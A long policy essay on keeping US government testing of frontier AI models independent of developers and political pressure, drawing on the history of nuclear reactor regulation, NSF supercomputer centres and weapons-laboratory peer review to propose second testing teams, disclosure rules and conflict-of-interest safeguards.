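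NIST took 17 months to go from the first public notice for its existing FFRDC, a cybersecurity center that MITRE runs, to the contract award (22 April 2013 to 24 September 2014). If the Commerce Department announced an AI laboratory in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would sign a contract in June 2028. Developers might release several generations of models before the laboratory tested its first. The revised rules require only one public notice, rather than the three that the federation's proposal expected, but they keep the 90-day wait, and the department would still have to choose an operator.

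NIST might save time by giving some tests to its cybersecurity FFRDC. Tests of whether a model can break into a computer, or whether users can get round its safeguards, could arguably fit that centre's purpose. The federation says the centre deals with security rather than general model evaluation, so tests of biological risks or of a model's behaviour would probably not fit. Changing the centre's basic mission would require the same steps as starting a new centre.

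The federation also admits that some FFRDCs have taken on work beyond their original missions, and critics have complained that agencies renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight of its laboratories, others complained of micromanagement. A testing laboratory could face both kinds of complaint, since its sponsor would want quick answers about each new model, while its researchers would want time to develop better methods.

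More fundamentally, an FFRDC can't fully replace CAISI. The sponsoring agency must have enough expertise to judge the FFRDC's work, and the federation assigns that job to CAISI. If CAISI's best testers moved to the laboratory for higher pay, the Commerce Department might no longer be able to judge the laboratory's tests. Congress would therefore have to fund both, and the department would need to rebuild CAISI's leadership before handing most of the testing to a contractor.

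The federation considered a cheaper addition, a non-profit foundation that would raise private money for NIST and run fellowships. A fellowship could bring in a university researcher for a year or two, but the federation doubted that a foundation could sustain technical work on the scale the department needs.

### Existing defence laboratories as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a second proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, that would avoid the long start-up. It concerns the classified hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the NSA's director has a large say in the standard and also decides which models meet it. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint existing FFRDCs to check the process, while government agencies keep the final decision.

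The federation names four candidates: a MITRE security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources but calls this manageable, without giving an estimate.

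These centres may not have enough people who know frontier models well. In its earlier proposal, the federation said that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work focused on defence, not on the broad evaluation of frontier models that NIST needs. Both proposals can be right, because checking a hacking benchmark is a narrower job than evaluating a model's behaviour, biological knowledge and safeguards. But they could conflict, because the Commerce Department would have to show that no existing organisation could do its new laboratory's work, and a sceptical official could point to the four defence centres.

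The centres are also less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The Defense Department sponsors all four, and the NSA is part of that department. The computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses works mainly for the NSA itself, so it would be an odd choice to check the NSA's decisions. The other three would be better placed, though they would still be checking another part of the department that pays them.

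The extra time matters because developers give the government access for at most 30 days before trusted partners get the model. If an assessor spent ten of those days repeating the NSA's test, the government would lose a third of its time unless both could work at once. The assessors could instead examine the benchmark between releases, using open-weight models and older closed ones. They could check whether the tasks measure real hacking ability and whether the threshold makes sense, then repeat the test on a new model only when its score was close to the threshold.

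## Keeping the testers independent of the companies

NSF wanted its supercomputer centres to help the companies that supplied them. In March 1987 Gordon Bell, the computer designer who ran NSF's computing directorate, listed support for the American supercomputer industry among the programme's original goals. His notes, in the Computer History Museum's *CISE NSF Centers for ASC division*, also describe the centres as "beta" sites, which would try out manufacturers' latest machines and find their faults early. Bell was less sure about closer links with suppliers and a programme for industrial users, putting a question mark after each.

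Six months earlier he had written that the centres should take the lead in comparing the cost-effectiveness of all kinds of computers. That would have brought them close to grading their suppliers, and his own comparison shows one difficulty. The ETA-10 was not due until June 1987, so he could only estimate that it would deliver about eight times the performance per dollar of a Cray. Its maker closed two years after that date.

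Companies also joined the centres' affiliate schemes and bought machine time. These ties did little harm because the centres mainly produced science. A paper on how galaxies form could not hurt Cray's sales, and other astronomers could check the result on another company's machine. A generous supplier might influence which computer a centre bought next, but users would soon complain if it worked badly. If the centres had published safety ratings of computers, readers would have had good reason to doubt a favourable rating, because manufacturers contributed at least a third as much as NSF did.

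### An agency with two jobs

The national laboratories had to judge an industry that their sponsor was promoting. From 1947 to 1975 they belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and also decided whether each station was safe enough to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety decisions, and a history it published describes how the AEC's two jobs conflicted.

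In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an advanced reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. But the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before the reactor ran. The commissioners also refused to give the governor of Michigan the advisers' report.

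The next year Congress required the AEC to publish its advisers' reports on licensing cases and hold public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill on accident insurance for reactor owners, which the AEC and the industry badly wanted.

The laboratories' findings could also be unwelcome. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 report from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964. Reactors were larger by then, so the new estimates were even worse, and the AEC did not publish them.

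Meanwhile, the regulators could not keep up with the industry. Between 1965 and 1970 their staff grew by about 50% and their caseload by about 600%, which left each person with nearly five times as many cases.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel is still decaying. Water carries the heat away. If a large pipe broke, that water would escape, and an emergency system would have to replace it before the fuel melted.

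At first the AEC's experts relied on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in radioactive material if the emergency cooling system failed. Then utilities ordered much larger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melted fuel in a large reactor might break through the containment. Public safety now depended on the emergency water reaching the fuel, and researchers had very little experimental evidence that it would.

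The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build a small test reactor in Idaho called LOFT (for "loss of fluid test"). The project fell years behind schedule. Weak management and design changes caused some of the delay, but the AEC also took money from LOFT for breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, called the breeder a priority national goal.

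While LOFT was delayed, scientists in Idaho ran smaller experiments from November 1970 to March 1971. They heated a model core only nine inches long with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

The result showed that the methods engineers used to predict such accidents could be badly wrong, though it did not show that real emergency systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and design. The AEC tried to keep the news from the public and even from Congress's atomic energy committee. Utilities were demanding faster licences, and Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder.

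In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that limited how much heat a reactor could produce. The rules took effect immediately, without the usual comment period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called them vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

### Pressure on the laboratory scientists

According to *Proving the Principle*, an official history from Idaho National Laboratory, Idaho's researchers had to explain their results to people in Washington who were reluctant to believe them. The researchers also felt they were losing the freedom to choose their own research problems. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, thought research should concentrate on making emergency cooling so reliable that fuel could never melt. His view was defensible, but it left little room for scientists who wanted to find out what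 would happen if the cooling failed.

According to committee minutes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Stephen Hanauer, an AEC safety adviser, once had trouble getting $100,000 of safety research money redirected, but got it when the need became undeniable. The magazine Science published more serious allegations, including that Shaw's division forbade direct contact between safety researchers and the regulators who needed their results. The son of an Oak Ridge scientist, writing on the website Energy from Thorium, accuses Shaw of trying to drive one of his father's colleagues out of safety research. His account is a partisan family recollection, so the minutes are better evidence.

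The AEC hoped that public hearings would settle the cooling question. The hearings began in January 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Wellock recounts that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff member who disagreed with its position. The hearings made public the disagreements among the agency's experts. Oak Ridge scientists testified that the metal tubes around the fuel became brittle in accident conditions, and their evidence helped bring about lower limits on reactor power. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

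None of this shows that the AEC falsified a result. Its regulators responded to the Idaho experiments by tightening the rules within months. But the agency's interest in promoting reactors influenced which research it paid for and how much it told the public. An AI testing body with similar ties might report every score accurately and still put off the tests most likely to embarrass a partner company.

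### The 1974 split and the Idaho tests

In 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency should act as a referee and not fight the industry's battles. This came too late to restore trust. In 1974 Congress gave the AEC's regulatory work to the new NRC. It gave the laboratories and the job of developing nuclear power to another new agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department.

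The NRC finished the LOFT project without its own reactor laboratory. It paid for the tests, and the Energy Department's laboratory in Idaho ran them. Critics were still pointing out that nobody had given an emergency cooling system a real test, according to Time. The first test with nuclear fuel was on 9 December 1978, nearly eight years after the experiments with the model core.

| | Model core, 1970–71 | LOFT, from 1978 | Large commercial reactor |
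|---|---|---|---|
| Length of core | 0.2 metres | 1.7 metres | 3.7 metres |
| Source of heat | Electricity | Nuclear fuel | Nuclear fuel |
| Heat output | Not comparable | 50 megawatts | About 3,000 megawatts |
| Emergency water | About 90% lost | A small part lost | Never tested at this size |

In the first test, the engineers simulated a complete break in a large pipe. Water cooled the whole core again within seconds, before the emergency system had taken effect. The forecasts had not included this early cooling, so the fuel stayed cooler than expected, according to the *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2*. In 1982 the engineers deliberately prevented the early cooling, and the metal around the fuel reached about 800°C, well below the licensing limit.

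*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) concluded that such an accident was much less severe than experts had first expected. The emergency system worked even when engineers disabled parts of it, and the loss of water through the break was not a serious concern. LOFT had about a sixtieth of the power of a large commercial reactor, so engineers still had to use computer models to apply its results to full-sized plants.

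The critics were right that the AEC did not know whether emergency cooling would work, but their worst fears about it were probably wrong. The AEC could have said in 1971 that it was uncertain and put more money into LOFT. Instead, it lost the public's trust over a system that later performed well in tests.

The split changed the regulators' legal mandate faster than it changed their habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

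### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's laboratories, now promotes AI as well. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the government's supercomputers, AI systems and scientific data. The order also directed the energy secretary to arrange collaboration with outside partners that had advanced AI or computing, according to GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026) presents the mission as a way to secure American leadership in AI.

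Twenty-four organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations to Advance the Genesis*. A consortium that includes all 17 of the department's national laboratories now manages much of the cooperation.

Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that 11 companies had promised the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. OpenAI's pledge alone is 20 times CAISI's annual budget. The department also required large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding to have an industry partner.

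These partnerships could make a bad test result awkward for the Energy Department. If one of its laboratories found that a partner's model could help an amateur make a weapon, officials who relied on that model for their own programme would have a reason to ask for another round of tests before telling anyone. The AEC had a similar reason to keep quiet about the Idaho experiments.

No public evidence shows that Genesis has changed or delayed a test of an AI model. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's director, Darío Gil, rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Even if true, those claims would not show that AI testing had suffered. But competition for money was one cause of LOFT's delays, so a testing programme inside the department would need a budget that the head of Genesis could not cut or redirect.

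The best safeguard is to split the mandates, as Congress did in 1974. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do the opposite by putting compulsory AI testing in the same department as Genesis. Congress could instead give an outside body the money and authority to choose the tests, hire the laboratories to run them and publish the results. The NRC used this arrangement for LOFT, and it would still give testers access to classified computers and nuclear specialists.

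CAISI has a milder version of the same problem, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Moving it would be disruptive, but Congress could require it by law to test and publish, so that this work did not depend on a department with other priorities.

### Scale AI's part in designing tests

CAISI also has a partner, Scale AI, that works for the companies it tests. Scale AI sells developers data and services for training and evaluating their models. In February 2025, it announced an agreement with CAISI to design new tests together. Scale AI would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the government.

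Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) says that the company has worked with leading developers since 2023. One of them, Meta, trains its own frontier models and bought nearly half of Scale AI in June 2025.

A company in this position could avoid questions that its customers' models answer badly, or let its customers learn what kind of question to expect. There is no public evidence that Scale AI has done either. CAISI also has its own tests, such as the private programming test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse than DeepSeek's own figures suggested.

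Letting developers choose whether to share their results is a more obvious weakness, because it can mislead the government even if every test is fair. Suppose ten developers test their safeguards, and attackers get through 5% of the time on the best model, 10% on the next, and so on up to 50% on the worst. The average is 27.5%. If the four developers with the weakest safeguards keep their results private, the government sees an average of 17.5%.

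Scale AI now seems to want a different arrangement. In May 2026 it complained that developers control what gets tested and what they disclose. It proposed that outside evaluators, which it called the "backbone" of the system it wants, report their findings to the government. Scale AI would profit from such a system, but its argument has some merit because outside companies can add testers faster than a small federal office can hire them, as the encryption programme's private laboratories do.

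CAISI could use contractors such as Scale AI more safely if it:

- paid for the tests itself and received every result at the same time as the developer
- owned the questions, so that it could give them to another contractor
- made contractors disclose which developers own part of them or buy from them
- barred contractors from testing an owner's or a major customer's model

If most evaluation companies work for most developers, the last rule could leave CAISI with nobody to hire for some tests. CAISI could then run those tests itself or use an FFRDC, whose conflict-of-interest rules are already strict.

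### Donated computing and friendly lobbying

A supercomputer centre could use a donated Cray for any research, but AI companies often donate credits that researchers can spend only on the company's own service. A testing body with free credits from OpenAI might therefore use an OpenAI model to grade answers, including those from other OpenAI models. It might also test OpenAI's models more often than a rival's because those tests are free, or avoid tests that could lead OpenAI to stop giving it credits.

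The Genesis donations are for science, and nothing public suggests that a donor has used them to influence a test. The simplest safeguard is to refuse computing from any company whose models the body tests. The body would then have to buy its own. At current prices, with a cache, 24 short tests would cost about $200,000 a year, or 2% of CAISI's budget. Long tests could cost 50 times as much, so the body might be tempted to accept help with those. It could instead ask Congress for the money or run open-weight models at a national laboratory.

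Political support is harder to refuse. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which would probably improve testing. But a testing body that counts on a developer's support in Congress has a reason not to offend that developer just before a budget vote. A developer could also lobby for the tests it prefers, such as tests of Chinese models, and say nothing about tests of its own models.

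No published CAISI result shows signs of this, and CAISI has not yet received a budget increase that it might owe to OpenAI. Disclosure would help outsiders notice a problem. The body could publish a list of its meetings with developers, and each company could report what it had asked Congress to fund.

A compulsory levy would protect the testers' independence better, because a developer could not reduce its payment after a bad result. A levy of 0.05% on a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would raise $10 million, as much as CAISI has now. But the testers' income would rise with the industry's sales, which would give them a small interest in its success. Congress could avoid this by fixing the total and dividing it among developers according to their size.

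Anderson's 1957 tactic could be useful here. If developers want a bill badly enough, members of Congress can attach conditions the companies would otherwise resist. A bill that gave developers relief from state laws, for example, could also require them to provide their models for testing and let the testers publish.

### Testers who have worked for developers

People who have trained frontier models are often the best at testing them, but they may own shares in a former employer or have friends there. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. The UK institute has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and there is no public evidence that they have treated either company leniently. Collin Burns lost the CAISI job before anyone could judge whether his time at Anthropic affected his decisions.

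A criminal law already bars American federal employees from official work on matters that affect their own finances, so a tester who owns shares in a developer would generally have to sell them or stay away from its models. Ethics rules also require new employees to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year if people could reasonably question their impartiality, unless the agency decides otherwise.

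After testers leave, they can't represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but they can usually still work for the company and advise it behind the scenes. A former tester who knows the secret questions could therefore do a lot of damage without breaking this rule, though a separate duty to protect confidential information would still apply.

Keeping testers away from their former employers' models excludes far fewer people than refusing to hire from developers. Suppose a body has 12 senior testers, and eight of them recently came from four developers, two from each. If those eight don't test their former employers' models, at least ten testers are available for any test. If the body refused to hire anyone from a developer, it would have only four.

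Waiting periods after people leave are more expensive. Few good testers would accept a government salary if they then had to spend a year without work in their field, so the body could pay them to wait. In the example of 40 testers who stay five years on average, eight leave each year. Paying each of them for six months at the top federal salary of $197,200 would cost about $790,000 a year. The body could save money by requiring the wait only for people who had seen the current secret questions, and it could replace those questions while they waited.

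### Staying close enough to learn

The argument against strict separation dates back to the 1950s. After the dispute over the Detroit reactor, the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee considered whether to split the AEC's conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power between separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Nuclear experts were scarce then, as people who have trained frontier models are now.

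Testers would also lose sources of information, such as the documents and daily contact with engineers that Anthropic once provided. A tester who never speaks to a developer may not know that a model has a new tool, or that an odd refusal comes from a filter rather than the model.

The AEC's troubles support this argument in one respect. If the allegations in *Science* were right, the agency kept its safety researchers away from its regulators, who had to write rules without talking to the people who understood the experiments. The 1974 split separated the money from the decisions, but the NRC could still work with the scientists in Idaho.

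A company can be right about a danger but wrong about how likely it is. In the 1960s General Electric warned that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident, as Wellock explains, and the Three Mile Island accident later began with one. But General Electric also put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine fault at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called that estimate nonsense, and experts in three countries put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The AEC needed to hear General Electric's warning, but it also needed people who could calculate the odds themselves.

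An AI testing body can stay just as independent by asking developers how their models work and then choosing its own tests. It can show a developer a draft report and correct any factual errors. If the developer still objects to the score, the body can print the objection beside it.

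## Keeping the results independent of the government

A testing body can publish a developer's objection alongside a score only if the government allows the score to be published. The NSF centres seldom had to worry about the government blocking results. Panels of scientists chose most of the projects, and NSF expected researchers to publish. Officials decided which centres to fund, but they had little reason to care about the results of, for example, a galaxy simulation.

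Politicians can still argue about the money. In August 2026, two Democrats on the House science committee demanded that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, explain the office's use of NSF funds for a programme called Grand Research Challenges (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money*, 2026). Both belong to the opposition, and a dispute about which research to fund is much less serious than the suppression of a result.

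When a government body tests AI models for national security, officials choose which dangers it examines and can classify what it finds. They may also dislike a result, for example if a model their own department has just bought does badly.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its results on American models. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it released joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

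In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which also relies on the Journal, links the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

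One objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, who wrote to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

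The halt was only partial. CAISI's 8 July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 included results for American models. On a test of building working attacks on a web browser's software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The public could still learn how well some American models hack, but only because CAISI needed them for comparison with a Chinese one.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

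Executive Order 14409 left the details of its voluntary testing to a framework, which the White House completed at the start of August. The framework was also expected to cover confidentiality, theft by insiders and the protection of companies' intellectual property. The order does not require the White House to publish the framework, and three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details.

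On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI could not publish its assessments. Khanna (2026) was especially concerned about tests of Chinese propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to run such tests and publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reports that the latest evaluations omitted these tests. The GLM-5.2 report supports him, since it covers capabilities, hacking and safeguards but not propaganda, which CAISI had measured in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking seven months earlier.

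On 1 September a non-profit group sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

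Protect Democracy's lawsuit is a better source for what the government has refused to disclose than for what the framework contains, because the group had not seen the framework when it sued. Its claim that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products goes further than the published order, which rules out compulsory approval.

### White House supervision and the NSA

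The administration planned to move the three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the news report that Reuters relayed in October. On 8 November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, according to the story, which ABC News carried.

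The two accounts are consistent, but both depend on unnamed officials, and no published order describes the arrangement. An informal reporting line is also harder to challenge than a formal one, because Congress might never see a written instruction if a White House official asked a tester to soften a finding.

The Associated Press also says, too broadly, that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. On 24 November it released draft guidance on uplift studies, and NIST is accepting public comments until 22 February. CAISI can evidently still publish methods and some tests of Chinese models.

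The most serious allegation came in December, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models and examines them more closely than the public knows. He added that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name the models, his sources or the legal power that officials used. If he is right, developers face something close to a licensing system, although the order says its process must not create one.

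VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. A day later Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. VandeHei writes that the labs were "asked" and Wheatley that they were "told", and outsiders cannot tell which is more accurate without seeing the request.

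OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

### What secrecy protects

Encryption is the strongest example for secrecy. A report describing a promising attack would help anyone with enough computing power finish it, and organisations need years to replace old encryption. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the companies' work.

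Less dramatic results can help attackers too. Criminals can use a ranking of models by hacking score to choose which one to use. Details of the test can help them even more, because they show which kinds of attack the government looks for. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she explains that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

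The NSA also has the staff for this work. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, and many already hold the clearances that CAISI's staff would have to obtain. CAISI has tested leading models for two years and, according to Transformer, is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, so VandeHei is probably exaggerating when he calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of attacking such models to find their weaknesses. But CAISI could not match the NSA's knowledge of how foreign governments break into networks.

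Supporters of the new reporting line also have the practical argument that officials close to the president may listen to CAISI more and find it more money. Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

These arguments justify hiding particular facts for a time, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the whole process. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many models the NSA tested, which companies took part or how a developer can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get new models early, because outsiders currently can't judge whether a company deserved its place.

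### One agency setting and applying the standard

The federation's main objection is that the NSA's director helps set the hacking standard and then decides alone which models meet it. The Treasury Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, also help set the standard. In the federation's view, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake.

For example, suppose the secret benchmark has 300 tasks, and a model gets extra scrutiny if it solves at least 60% of them, or 180. A new model solves 195, but the grading software wrongly fails 30 of those solutions. The recorded score is 165, or 55%, so the model doesn't get the extra scrutiny. If the NSA repeats the test with the same software, it will probably get the same wrong result.

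Publishing results gives outsiders a chance to notice such problems. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the browser test. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, first released two weeks later, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same test. Any reader can see the difference and ask about it. It may have an innocent cause, such as a change in the set-up, and it does not alter the conclusion that GLM-5.2 was behind the best American models.

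NIST has already faced suspected interference from another agency, the NSA. In 2006 it published a standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption, and one of the methods had come from the NSA. The next year two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. They could find this flaw only because the standard was public. NIST didn't withdraw the method until 2014, after documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it.

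The NSA's double role adds to the problem. It protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is good at hacking is both a danger and a useful tool to the agency. No public evidence suggests that this has influenced a test, but a company whose model the agency held back would still have reason to want a second opinion.

Congress can't easily provide an independent check on the results. Hickok points out that the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Even a developer may not learn its model's score if its staff lack clearances.

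Officials can also act on information from outside the tests. The export order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June apparently followed a tip from another company, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. The government had not had time to start its classified testing. The public does not know who has the final say on whether a model is safe to release, a question the Brennan Center also raises.

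### How the weapons laboratories check each other

The government has had to check secret work before. Los Alamos and Livermore each designed some of the nuclear weapons still in the US stockpile. The country stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so scientists now assess the weapons using computer simulations, smaller experiments and records of old tests. Few outsiders can examine their evidence.

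The laboratories and Congress have built up several checks:

1. The laboratory that designed a weapon assesses its safety and reliability every year.
2. Scientists at the other laboratory make their own assessment, using their own computer codes.
3. Each laboratory's director appoints a "red team" of experts to challenge the conclusions.
4. The director reports to the secretaries of energy and defence, and must say whether any problem requires an explosive test.
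5. The secretaries pass the report to the president without changing it, and the president sends it to Congress. Both can add comments.

Congress wrote the last three steps into law in 2002. The fifth step is especially useful because it prevents officials from deleting findings they dislike, though they can still dispute them.

Outside scientists with clearances also review the laboratories' work. Many of these reviews come from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government since 1960. Because their salaries come mainly from universities, they can criticise a weapons programme without risking their jobs.

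### What the reviews caught and where they were weak

The public rarely learns what Los Alamos and Livermore found wrong with each other's designs, because the details are secret. The reviews by outside scientists have left a better public record.

In 1990 three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of nuclear weapons. Three-dimensional simulations of accidents, recently made possible by faster supercomputers, had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than the designers had believed. The panel described the problem in a public report and recommended safer designs.

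JASON has also corrected officials' assumption that the plutonium cores of American weapons might last only 45 to 60 years. In 2006 it reviewed new studies from both laboratories and agreed that most types would last at least a century, which weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to make replacement cores. A year later JASON warned that a proposed new warhead needed more work before anyone could certify it without an explosive test, and Congress soon stopped paying for the project.

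The system also has weaknesses. In 2015 the National Academies found that Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the nuclear parts of weapons well. But Sandia, which is responsible for most of the other parts, had no comparable laboratory to check its work. The National Academies also worried that scientists who had never designed and built a weapon would eventually review one another's work. They recommended regular design competitions that ended in a prototype without nuclear material.

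The two laboratories are not fully independent of each other either. The same agency pays for both, they rely on the same old test data, and the University of California has helped run both since they opened. Every review could therefore miss a mistake in something they share.

A review can also have little effect after it ends. In 2019 JASON found that the laboratories had given too little priority to plutonium research over the previous decade. That year the Defense Department ended the contract that supported JASON, and the NNSA had to arrange a new one to keep the group working.

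### A version for AI

An AI testing programme could copy most of these checks. The order requires none of them for the NSA's hacking tests, though a secret framework may include some.

| Check | Nuclear weapons | Hacking tests under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Second team | The other laboratory | Not required |
| Outside reviewers with clearances | JASON and others | Not required |
| Report to Congress | Every year, unchanged | Not required |
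| Public information | Occasional unclassified reports | Framework withheld |

A second team could repeat the NSA's tests, and CAISI is one candidate. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing on classified systems, and it runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. But CAISI now reports to the White House, which makes it less independent than it was. A team at a weapons laboratory would have the protection of a contractor, though the department that oversees the laboratory also runs the Genesis Mission. Another option is to use defence research centres, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

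The second team needs its own tasks as well as its own staff. Suppose each team overlooks a dangerous ability in one of every five models that have it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both teams overlook it in

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or one model in 25. Now suppose that half of each team's mistakes come from a fault in tasks that they share. Both teams then miss the ability together in at least 10% of cases, and in about 11% once their separate mistakes are included. That is one model in nine, so sharing the tasks would waste much of the benefit of a second team.

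For short tests, the extra staff would cost far more than the extra computing. Ten testers at the top federal salary would cost almost $2 million a year. To avoid delaying a release, both teams would have to test at the same time, and the developer would have to give each access.

A testing body could publish a short summary when a model goes on sale and the details 90 days later. The summary could give the version tested, the type of danger, whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the two teams agreed. Security researchers commonly follow a similar practice, giving a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public.

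Some details, such as a method for breaking encryption, would have to stay secret for much longer. An official who wants a longer delay should have to give reasons in writing, and the delay should end automatically unless the official renews it. Otherwise a temporary delay could easily become permanent.

A foreign partner would make it harder to suppress a result. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, after the reported halt, and Britain could presumably have published its own results if CAISI had withdrawn. This protection is weaker for American models, because UK AISI needs the developers' permission to test them before release.

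Testers could send their findings to Congress unaltered, as the weapons laboratories' directors do. The committees on intelligence and the armed services would get the classified version, and the science committees would get a public summary. Quarterly reports would make more sense than yearly ones because developers replace models every few months. Congress should also let the Government Accountability Office see the tests, since few members have the time or training to check them.

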